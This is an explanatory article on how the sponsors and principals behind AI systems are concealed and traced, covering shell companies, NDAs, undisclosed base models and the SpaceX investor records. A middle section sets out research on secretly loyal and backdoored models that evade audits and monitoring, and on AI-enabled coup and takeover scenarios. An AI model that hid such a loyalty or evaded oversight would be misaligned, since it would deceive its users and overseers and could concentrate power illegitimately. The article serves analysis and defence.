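# Hidden sponsors of AI development: how the people behind an AI system are concealed and how they can be found

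## Who stands behind an AI system, and what can be hidden

Many organisations contribute to a large AI model. Some supply money, others chips, land, data or labour, and usually one puts its name on the result. The sponsor of an AI system is whoever pays for or orders its development. The developer is the organisation that trains or builds it. Often one company is both, but if a ministry commissions a translation model from a contractor, the ministry is the sponsor and the contractor is the developer. A sponsor is hidden when the people who deal with the system (its users, officials, suppliers, sometimes its own builders) cannot find out who sponsors it.

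In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many parties can be involved. They searched the web for news about 36 large model providers and extracted a network of about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 documents. In one link they recorded, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accesses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

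### From the money to the release

A new company that plans to train a large language model first needs money, either from investors, who get a share of the company, or from a client, who gets the finished work. The founders know who signed the agreement, but they may know less about whose money it is. When the investor is a fund, its manager knows who put money into it, but the founders often don't. Engineers who join later and the eventual users know what the company has chosen to announce.

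The names on the company's register need not be those of its owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. If a woman controls an AI company through two holding companies and a cousin who votes his shares as she tells him, she is the beneficial owner and the cousin is a nominee.

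A shell company makes a sponsor harder to find. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines it as a company with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. Willowbend Capital LLC, a Delaware company, seems to have been one. According to Quartz, which cites local reporting, it applied for permits in Arkansas on behalf of Google, whose name did not appear in the public filings. In Delaware and Nevada, a founder can set up such a company without disclosing its owners or directors. The agent who does the paperwork knows who gave the instructions, but that person may be another intermediary.

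A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one deal, can look much the same on a register without hiding anyone. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital used one for Hyperion, a data centre site in rural Louisiana, and headlines about the deal named Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for the vehicle, and that Meta was to keep 20% of the site. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) explains that Meta used the vehicle to build without putting the full debt on its balance sheet.

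Training then needs computing power ("compute"), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A company that builds its own data centre needs land, and the seller may be among the last to learn who the buyer is. Quartz retells how three men offered a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250 acres of farmland without saying whose money it was. To learn more, he would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids its signers from revealing specified information. Local officials often know more than the neighbours because they have signed NDAs.

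When a company rents computing power, the cloud provider knows the name on the account and how the customer pays. That name can belong to a reseller, a firm that rents computing power and rents it out again. The end user, the party that uses the chips, could then be a laboratory training its model on the reseller's servers. The chip maker knows the cloud provider, the cloud provider knows the reseller, and perhaps only the reseller knows the laboratory.

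Models also need people to write, label and grade examples. The firms that recruit these workers know their client, or at least the next firm up, but the workers usually don't. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes projects that go by a nickname instead of the client's name, and NDAs that workers must often sign when they accept a task. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that employers justify the secrecy as a way to protect clients' trade secrets, and that workers don't learn what the labels are for either. Clients can also be military. The Pulitzer Center has published reporting that Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers to train AI, did work for a secretive US military unit.

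It is hard to check any of this with the workers. In Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, 75 of the 105 workers approached for interviews in Colombia and 68 of the 110 in Kenya declined to speak. Organisers and union leaders blamed the NDAs. They may well be right, but the number of refusals doesn't show whether workers were afraid of breaking a contract or of losing their next job.

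By the time training starts, knowledge of the project is spread across many separate places. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that the user at the end of the chain never learns of it. There is little reason to expect that a sponsor's name is more likely to reach the user.

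Many developers skip the most expensive part of training by starting from somebody else's model and training it further, which is called fine-tuning. They often don't say which model they used. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), this came out after Kimi employees dug into the model. A Cursor employee then said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage of training, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss". In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks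 AI. By that account, the use was licensed but undisclosed, apparently even to some of Moonshot's staff.

Companies further along the chain add their own instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation sees only the system prompts (standing instructions that steer a model's answers) that it wrote itself, so deployers and users are often unaware of what others have added. Any of these adjustments can also change whom the model serves. A model's principal is the actor whose interests someone has made it serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an AI company's executive as examples, and calls the loyalty secret when users, operators and auditors have not been told. A principal need not be a sponsor, since an employee could tamper with the training to make the model serve them without having funded it.

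Even the developer of an AI model may be unnamed at release. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi* reports that a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March 2026, with no maker's name, on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many models. Observers guessed that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made it, because its advertised specifications resembled what the press expected of DeepSeek's next model and the chatbot reported the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's. When Reuters asked the chatbot who had created it, it answered, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length." A week after the launch, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was an early build of its own. By then, according to Xiaomi, users had processed more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models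 process text. A notice on the model's page said that the unnamed provider was logging every prompt.

A developer can also keep a model for its own use. The model then has no outside users who might wonder whose it is, and no outsider can test it.

### What can be hidden, and how firmly

"Who is behind this model?" can mean who pays, who ordered the work, who uses the compute, or which earlier model or data the system derives from. People confuse these questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

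An investor in a fund provides money but doesn't order any work. A client who hires an independent contractor orders the work but owns no part of the contractor, so even an accurate register of company owners would list the contractor's shareholders and miss the client. Hyperion's financing is on record, but a list of lenders doesn't show whose models will run there. Composer 2's company and product were public, and only the model it was built from was undisclosed. For Hunter Alpha, all four questions were unanswered until Xiaomi made a statement.

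Concealment also varies in degree. In the mildest form, authorities can see a name that the public cannot. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains a standard under which countries must ensure that competent authorities have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners, which is different from making that information public.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) had the same structure. KYC, or "know your customer", is a supplier's duty to identify its customer and whoever stands behind that customer. Under the proposal, American cloud providers would collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and beneficial owners, keep the records for at least two years after the account closed, and protect them from third parties. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025.

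A contract can hide more, because it can stop people who know a name from passing it on. One nondisclosure agreement in West Memphis, Arkansas, required the city to claim every available exemption from the freedom of information law to withhold records, according to Quartz. A court may still be able to make the people who signed disclose what they know.

A false record, such as a purchase that lists the buyer's friend as the owner or an export form with the wrong end user, can mislead an investigator more than a missing one. FATF and Egmont Group studied 106 cases of concealed ownership and found that a large majority involved nominees, especially informal ones such as relatives and business associates. They judged only about half of the professional intermediaries in these schemes to be complicit, so a lawyer who files a false form may believe it is true. Appointing a nominee is lawful in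 most countries, but it becomes deceptive when someone presents the nominee as the real owner.

Companies ordinarily protect commercial secrets only through silence and contracts. Lawful state secrecy usually works the same way, except that a contractor who talks about a classified project may be committing a crime. Cursor's omission was a mild form of concealment. The Decoder reports no false statement about the base model. The company left the model's name out of a blog post, and outsiders identified it within about two days.

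### Why people want confidentiality

Most of those who keep a sponsor's name quiet have reasons they would give openly. Land buyers, for example, want to avoid driving up the price. In the 1960s Walt Disney Productions used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in central Florida from 51 owners, at an average of $182 an acre. Once people knew the buyer was Disney, land prices in the area rose by more than 1,000%. Data centre developers expect prices to rise in the same way if they are named. Quartz reports that farmland in central Ohio went from $30,000 an acre to more than $150,000, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it reflects the effect of rezoning for data centres, not of a famous buyer's name.

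Secrecy can also keep a company's plans from rivals. A developer scouting a site doesn't want a competitor to bid on the parcel next door, and a company that sends out data for labelling may reveal its next product through the kind of labels it requests. Anonymous testing on a platform like OpenRouter also gets a developer feedback that isn't influenced by its reputation. Jay Chesshir, who heads the chamber of commerce in Little Rock, Arkansas, defended NDAs with local governments by saying, "It's a common practice because it protects a company's private information."

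A military client would say that an adversary can use a list of the client's suppliers to learn what the client is building and whom to attack. Private investors would say that their holdings are their own business, and that publicity brings begging letters and sometimes threats. Even FATF and the Egmont Group, which focus on criminals, accept that companies, foundations and partnerships are important for legitimate commerce.

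Some of these reasons stop applying sooner than others. The land-price argument is much weaker once the buyer has the land, yet some of the NDAs with local officials run for years after the first proposal. Microsoft has in effect conceded this by saying it will stop using NDAs with local governments for its data centres but keep using them in private land purchases. None of the reasons, except perhaps the military one, does much to excuse a false statement to a regulator.

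### How outsiders find out

Outsiders learn about hidden sponsors from leaked or filed investor lists, court files about chip sales, land and permit records, government contracts, and audits of how a developer made a model. Researchers also plant secrets in models to see whether a test can find them. They know the right answer in advance, but they can only plant the kinds of secret they have thought of. Outside these experiments, a case becomes known because the concealment failed or the sponsor gave it up. For example, Xiaomi chose to claim Hunter Alpha, and Kimi's own people examined Composer 2. Nobody knows how many similar models remain unclaimed and unexamined, so the share of AI systems with a hidden sponsor is unknown.

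The bias can also affect which methods appear common, not just the total count. In the 106 cases that FATF and Egmont Group examined, shell companies were a key feature, while front companies, which do real business as a cover, appeared less often. Criminals may prefer shell companies, or front companies may be a better disguise, so that schemes using them are seldom detected. Because the sample includes only detected schemes, it cannot show which explanation is right.

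The map by Cen and colleagues can also miss relationships, though those it includes are mostly right. When the researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every field, and four of the other five had sources they could no longer check. But public documents omit private deals, the search was in English, and coverage is densest around the large providers where the search began. If the map shows no link between two organisations, they may have no relationship, or they may both have kept it quiet.

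Disclosure rules still depend on someone noticing when a disclosure is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that, for training data, consumers, data workers or data vendors who know the reported information is inaccurate may have to push for verification. But many data workers have signed NDAs, and many were never told who the client was.

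## Why a hidden sponsor could matter: the theoretical arguments

Much of the worry about hidden sponsors comes from arguments about what future AI systems could do for whoever controls them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country.

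### Three routes to power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. The argument that AI could remove this check rests on two premises. The first is that AI systems will surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers. Many researchers and industry leaders reportedly thought in 2025 that this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. The second is that very few people will control these systems, because training costs keep rising and because a company whose AI does its research may pull far ahead of its rivals. If both premises hold, somebody could seize power without needing many people's help.

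The argument doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Without a solution, a plotter might still attempt a coup with a system that only seems loyal, and later lose power to it.

The most open route is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. Forethought imagines a head of state who insists, as commander-in-chief, that new military robots follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but don't make clear which comes first. Nobody has to hide anything, and the arrangement may look legal until he gives an illegal order.

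The second route, a secret loyalty, requires concealment. The system appears to serve the ministry or army that bought it while working for someone else. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though they also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems an army uses.

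The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. They can do this openly, on grounds of national security, but they can act more freely if outsiders don't know how good the model is. Some versions need secrecy. For example, a company that had its robots build an army of drones would have to hide this from the government until the government could no longer stop it.

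These routes can also combine. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. If that model then did its best work only for him, he would also have exclusive access to its full abilities.

A coup plotter wouldn't need the support of the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to join the side they expect to win, so the plotter's main task is to convince them that everyone else has already joined. Davidson thinks that 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

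The plotters in these scenarios are mostly chief executives, presidents and generals, whose positions are public. Outside investors and secret clients hardly appear. The argument can be extended to them, but this takes extra steps and a clearer idea of what it means for a model to be secretly loyal.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

Joe Kwon and colleagues wrote *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They count a model's loyalty to its principal as a secret loyalty only if it is undisclosed and someone caused it intentionally.

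The definition excludes models that picked up a preference by accident and models instructed by published guidelines to favour their maker. It also excludes a general political slant, which has no particular principal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard tests reveal it fairly easily.

However, the definition also covers much ordinary business. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a university policy brief, warns that companies may steer AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) towards the companies' interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. If a travel company tunes its booking agent to prefer hotels that pay commission and doesn't tell customers, the agent meets the definition of a secret loyalty. Customers have reason to complain, but the arrangement doesn't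 threaten a country's government.

To tell such cases apart, Kwon and colleagues use two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty takes effect. It runs from a single trigger, such as a password, to a model that continuously assesses its situation. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model may do for its principal, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model selects as useful. Four imagined systems sit near the corners:

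| Imagined system | When the loyalty takes effect | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant in a defence ministry | Only in tenders for radar | Ranks one supplier first |
| Office assistant in a parliament | Only after someone types a certain password | Helps that person with anything, including tasks it refuses to do for others |
| News summariser | In any story, on any subject | Tones down whatever would embarrass one billionaire |
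| Research agent inside an AI company | At any time | Anything that seems likely to help an undisclosed investor and unlikely to attract notice |

The purchasing assistant has what computer scientists call a backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed signal. The research agent would need far more ability, because it would have to represent who the investor is and what he wants, spot an opportunity, and estimate the risk of getting caught. The central distinction in Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* is that the attacker chooses the behaviour in a backdoor but only the goal in a full secret loyalty.

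Researchers have built narrow loyalties into models, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tests of the models' answers mostly missed them. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal as the research agent does, but thought this could soon change.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues urge machine-learning researchers to make secret loyalties a priority. They argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical solutions because they are designed to evade such oversight. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because even if questioning the model reveals nothing, whoever arranged the loyalty may have left emails and payment records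 or made colleagues suspicious.

### A culprit with motives and money

A secret loyalty differs from ordinary misalignment mainly because a hidden sponsor is behind it. In ordinary misalignment, a system acquires bad aims during training without anyone wanting it to. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* compares the two in detail. An attacker has to reach the model through something the developer controls, such as data or code, and is likely to leave traces there. The attacker also has a career, a reputation and perhaps a fortune to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter them, but it has no effect on a training process. The people who might plausibly have a model made loyal to them are also fairly few, whereas no one can list all the strange aims a system might acquire by accident.

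But a human culprit also makes some things worse. An intelligent adversary can find out how auditors test models and prepare for those tests. A principal can supply a loyal model with money, legal protection and political contacts, while a model with a strange aim of its own has to trick people or bargain with them for everything it needs.

Attackers run a risk that defenders don't, because they win only if the model acquires exactly the loyalty they intended. If it acquires some other hidden aim, both sides lose. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped this would deter executives, since anyone who knows that an AI can hide a loyalty should wonder what it's hiding from them. Davidson was unconvinced, replying that a company that already trusts its safety tests enough to release a model may also trust them enough to give it a secret loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties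 differ from other schemer motivations* suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of losing control to the AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

A model can also become loyal to someone without anyone intending it. Fiction is full of creatures devoted to their makers, and a model trained on it might come to favour its developer's chief executive. This may have happened when Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. So finding that a model favours someone doesn't show that this person arranged it, and the finding is weaker evidence the more prominent the person is in the training data. Loyalty to an obscure fund manager would be much harder to explain as an accident, but somebody else could still have planted it, for instance to discredit him.

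### From funding to control

Most investors in an AI model get much less than a model that serves them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, examined Microsoft's publicly known partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC found that these partnerships included more than $20 billion of investment, and that the cloud companies received in return rights to equity and revenue, along with certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

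A share of revenue pays a sponsor regardless of how the model describes them. A right of consultation gives them information, perhaps about products the public hasn't seen. A control right might let them block a merger or choose a supplier, but it doesn't by itself let them decide how a model answers questions. They would also need a say in the model's training or instructions, or a way to influence someone who has one.

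Early access alone may give a sponsor a significant advantage. Suppose a sponsor can privately use an unreleased model that is far better at hacking than anything else available. The sponsor then has what Forethought calls exclusive access, even though nobody has altered the model. An audit for secret loyalties would correctly find none.

Hidden funding therefore doesn't imply hidden control. To get from one to the other, at least five more things have to be true:

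1. The sponsor wants the model to behave differently, and isn't content with a return on the money.
2. The sponsor has a lever, such as board votes, contract terms, the next payment or a hold over someone on the staff.
3. The lever reaches a person who can change the model, and that person goes along.
4. The change works as intended and survives later training and testing.
5. The people who know about it keep quiet.

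A list of investors can help only with the second point, if at all. A fund that secretly owns 2% of a developer through a shell company, with no votes, may have broken a disclosure rule, but it has little influence over the developer. A secret client who pays for an entire project has much more, because the client can write the desired behaviour into the order. The developer's staff may then knowingly build in a loyalty to the client that is secret only from the people who use the system.

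A sponsor could also gain control without investing in the company. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the best-placed conspirators inside a company would be the staff who shape a model's personality and goals late in training, ideally together with those who test it. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI automates AI research. If a state paid one of those insiders, even a complete and accurate list of the company's shareholders would not show the payment.

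### How worried to be

Banerjee sets three conditions for catastrophic harm from a secret loyalty. The model must acquire the loyalty the attacker intended, be able to hide it, and be capable enough and placed well enough to act on it. He considers the first condition met or nearly met. He expects the third to be met once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. He is least certain about whether a model can hide its loyalty. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and cut off private channels of communication, which nobody can do to a human spy, but he expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. He concludes that secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years.

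Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, mostly because a person is behind them. The attacker will probably use AI systems to do the technical research and will have to instruct them in ordinary language, so a company can monitor what people write to its systems instead of deciphering everything the systems do. If one company's model is secretly loyal to somebody, its competitors' models probably aren't, so a customer can use them to check one another. If a company catches an insider, it can fire that person and retrain the model with more confidence. Defenders might also be able to reproduce an attack in the laboratory and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim.

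The fifth advantage he lists is that defenders can test a model for loyalty to particular people. He counts roughly 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes all insiders with access to training systems. An investor hidden behind two shell companies isn't on the list, and an auditor can't test for loyalty to someone whose name they don't have. Ownership records could help by giving the auditor more names to test, although they don't show how a model behaves.

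The other advantages have gaps too, several of which Banerjee points out. Checking one company's model against another's requires companies of similar strength, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead. Firing people does little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can hack its way back in or recruit somebody else. He isn't confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring in place. Reading staff messages to AI systems may catch a junior engineer, but he worries most about senior executives, who he says can bypass monitoring. His comparison with misalignment may well be right, but that doesn't mean the defence is easy.

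Others might accept all this and still think open favouritism is the bigger problem. Davidson gives the case for this view on AXRP. A company that trains a secretly loyal model has to fear that someone will find the loyalty five years later with a better test, while a president who openly demands obedient military systems, claiming a legitimate reason, has no secret to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that executive-branch officials have no incentive to audit models for hidden objectives that favour them.

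The usual reply is that courts, legislators and the press can object to an openly loyal army before anyone deploys it, while a secret loyalty may give them no warning. That's true, but their objections can fail. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems despite media outcry and resignations, and the judiciary lets him. Better detection of hidden sponsors would not stop him. For anyone whose main concern is a coup, open loyalty deserves at least as much attention as secret loyalty.

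Employees might also notice. Davidson agrees that a planned coup would fail if the company told its staff about it and asked them to keep quiet, because they are part of the wider society and talk about remarkable things. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, since this took a lot of technical work. But it argued that if AI systems later replace most of the human researchers, an executive could have the work done without involving another person, and few people would be left to see it.

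This reply is convincing only to the extent that companies remove people from the work. A company can automate most of its research and still have several teams who understand what goes into a model. But even attentive employees may each see too little to recognize a problem. Someone who finds an odd set of training examples can easily take it for an experiment, and someone who suspects worse may be bound by an NDA.

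When Filan asked for a number, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps at 40% each, then wondered whether it should be higher because either a company or a head of state could be behind the coup. The 10% includes open takeovers by a head of state, so his estimate for a coup through a secret loyalty would have to be lower, and lower still if the coup served an unidentified outside sponsor.

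## Hidden investors and donors: what leaks, filings and inquiries have shown

In June 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit American news outlet, published findings from a private list of investors in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The list belonged to Tomales Bay Capital, a firm that bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and charged fees to the funds' investors. It included hundreds of investors not previously known to the public, at least a dozen of whom had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia.

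SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it bought xAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists AI as one of the company's three businesses, beside rockets and satellite internet. But the dozen investors bought into a rocket company between 2018 and 2021, before xAI existed. Any who still held their stakes in 2026 became part-owners of an AI laboratory without having set out to. The list is therefore better evidence of how an investor can stay hidden than of who wanted Grok built.

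### The SpaceX investor list

The dozen investments ranged from $800,000 to $40 million, and the investors ProPublica could identify seem to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. A company owned by David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi, put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020. MPCi has also backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. The US government has sanctioned two satellite companies that MPCi invested in, alleging that they helped the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Spacety, one of the sanctioned Chinese space companies, has denied supporting Wagner. ProPublica reports no evidence that Su did anything improper. MPCi replied that Su is a Singapore citizen who lives there and has received no nonpublic information about SpaceX.

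Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, put in about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. Iqbaljit Kahlon, who runs Tomales Bay, told SpaceX's chief financial officer in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family. But the money that went into SpaceX may have come from another Bracket client. Bracket didn't respond to ProPublica. About $10 million more came from AM FIG Cayman Limited, an obscure company with an address in Doha.

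An address is weak evidence of who an investor is. Tomales Bay's lawyer said the vast majority of the listed investors, if not all, are not citizens of Russia, China or any other foreign adversary, and that some with mailing addresses in those countries live elsewhere. Some of the funds may own shares in other companies, so the sums listed are not necessarily all invested in SpaceX.

None of these investors could have decided a shareholder vote. Su's $15 million would have bought about 0.05% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. Musk held 84.3% of the votes in June 2026, according to the prospectus. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar at Indiana University who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question is whether investors in China got nonpublic information that they could pass to competitors.

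In 2021 Kahlon, acting as a middleman, promised a potential investor in China quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with its chief financial officer. His firm's lawyer says the firm's investors have received only the funds' financial figures, including quarterly valuations. Both accounts can be true, because SpaceX cancelled that investor's deal. Nobody has shown that any investor on the list received what Kahlon promised.

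The list became public only because two investors' dispute over the cancelled deal went to court in Delaware, where the list was a sealed trial exhibit. ProPublica asked the court to unseal it. *How free legal support from RCFP helped ProPublica uncover SpaceX's foreign investors*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, recounts that a judge ruled in January 2026 that Tomales Bay had shown no good cause to keep the investors confidential, and that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling months later. By then, the dozen investments were five to eight years old. The reporter Justin Elliott said the work would not have been possible without free lawyers.

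### What SpaceX knew

It is unclear whether SpaceX didn't know about its Chinese investors or knew and preferred not to see their names. Kahlon testified that the company tries to avoid investors from China because it is a defence contractor, but finds them acceptable if they invest through offshore companies, for example in the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, testified that SpaceX has no formal policy, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy", and that he asks fund managers to stay away from Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners.

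For its 2025 report on this testimony, ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about the practice. Twelve had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except to conceal Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing it to hide foreign investment. Some thought SpaceX might be hiding larger Chinese holdings from regulators, but they said it might also, more innocently, want to keep the press and Congress away from legal investments. All of them were reacting mainly to one man's testimony. In the public part of his deposition, nobody asked Johnsen whether going offshore made Chinese money acceptable, though he said he trusted Kahlon to bring in only investors the company approved of.

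Later that year ProPublica published more of Kahlon's testimony, in which he said that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", SpaceX's list of shareholders, which would mean the company knew their names. He didn't identify them or say how much they owned. SpaceX, which had fought the release of the records, didn't respond to questions.

In the cancelled deal, SpaceX seems to have learned of an investor from the news. In 2021 Leo Group, a Shanghai company, sent Kahlon $50 million for SpaceX shares. A Leo executive later testified that the company had been told it would be best not to disclose SpaceX's name. But Leo mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing, and the Chinese business press reported it. Kahlon testified that he had planned to tell Johnsen about Leo and expected him to approve. Johnsen saw the articles first, and SpaceX stopped the purchase. He said the coverage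 was unhelpful for a government contractor and gave competitors something to use against the company. Kahlon's firm continued to buy SpaceX shares.

### How layers of funds hide an investor

Only Kahlon's firm stood between Leo and SpaceX. More intermediaries make an investor much harder to find. Suppose a mining magnate wants $5 million of shares in an AI developer that would turn him away. His lawyer sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands and acts as its director. The company joins twenty other investors in a Cayman fund. The fund puts its money into a Delaware special purpose vehicle run by a manager in California, and the vehicle buys the shares.

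The developer's cap table now lists one new investor, the Delaware vehicle. If the developer asks the Californian who is behind it, he can truthfully name the Cayman fund. The Cayman manager can truthfully provide a list of 21 investors, one of which is a British Virgin Islands company with a lawyer as its director. Only the lawyer knows about the magnate. If the developer asks each manager to certify that no forbidden investor is involved, the Californian may sign in good faith because the Cayman manager has signed.

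The Tomales Bay list, which a court made public, includes several shell companies whose owners are still unknown. One of them, a Delaware company called HAL9001 Partners Fund I, invested roughly $10 million in 2020. The venture capitalist who signed its incorporation papers didn't answer when ProPublica asked whose money it was.

Most people in such funds aren't hiding. The company finance newsletter OnlyCFO explains that a vehicle is convenient for everyone because it lets a startup record one shareholder instead of fifty. When vehicles buy into other vehicles, each may charge its own fee, so extra layers often exist because somebody profits from selling access. The Indian Express' *How do so many people already own Elon Musk’s SpaceX?* cites a New York Times count of more than 170 vehicles with "SpaceX" in their names, most set up in the previous six years. SpaceX's investors include the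 rapper 2 Chainz, the hosts of the podcast "Rich Habits" and more than 150 of its followers.

Some companies try to forbid the practice. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, doesn't let special purpose vehicles acquire its stock, and treats any transfer its board hasn't approved as void. It also warns against funds that offer indirect access through "forward contracts", in which a seller promises to hand over shares later and can stay on the register until then. These contracts are risky for buyers because Anthropic won't recognise them as shareholders. But Anthropic can only enforce its rule if it finds out about a contract, and neither party has much reason to disclose it.

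An investor who hides from the company this well also gives up most of his influence over it, since its staff can't do favours for someone they've never heard of. But information from the company can still reach him through the manager and the funds.

### Personal stakes in AI companies

An investor can also stay out of public view without layers of intermediaries. The Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reported in May 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had put his own money into Anthropic when it was a startup. The newspaper gave neither the amount nor the date, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the stake had gone unreported for at most about five years. Anthropic presumably knew, since early personal investors usually buy from the company. The Financial Times doesn't report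 whether Google, itself a large investor in Anthropic, knew.

This looks like ordinary privacy. No report suggests that Hassabis influenced Anthropic's work through his shares. He may have had more influence because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly considers him a role model. The conflict of interest mostly concerns his job at Google, where he held a senior position while standing to gain from a competitor's success. Semafor took the news as a sign of how concentrated power is at the top of the industry. Hassabis has also invested in Inflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence, which former colleagues founded.

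In 2021, Anthropic named Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as an investor but didn't disclose how much he paid or what share he got, according to EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021*. Bloomberg's sources later put his stake at about 1%, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

Going public doesn't necessarily reveal such stakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus is very detailed about insiders, even listing the 9,410 shares of one director, Reed Hastings, worth roughly $700,000 at the planned price. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus doesn't name outside investors who hold less than 5% and aren't selling. That leaves out the venture capital firm Sequoia, which has reportedly invested $3 billion, and could easily leave out a stake like Hassabis's.

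Other investors are simply little known. The Information's *Shroud of Secrecy Cloaks Star Investor Behind Cognition, Ramp* is about a backer of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Founders can know such an investor well even if the public has never heard of them. A private investor doesn't deceive anyone just by avoiding publicity.

### Earlier cases

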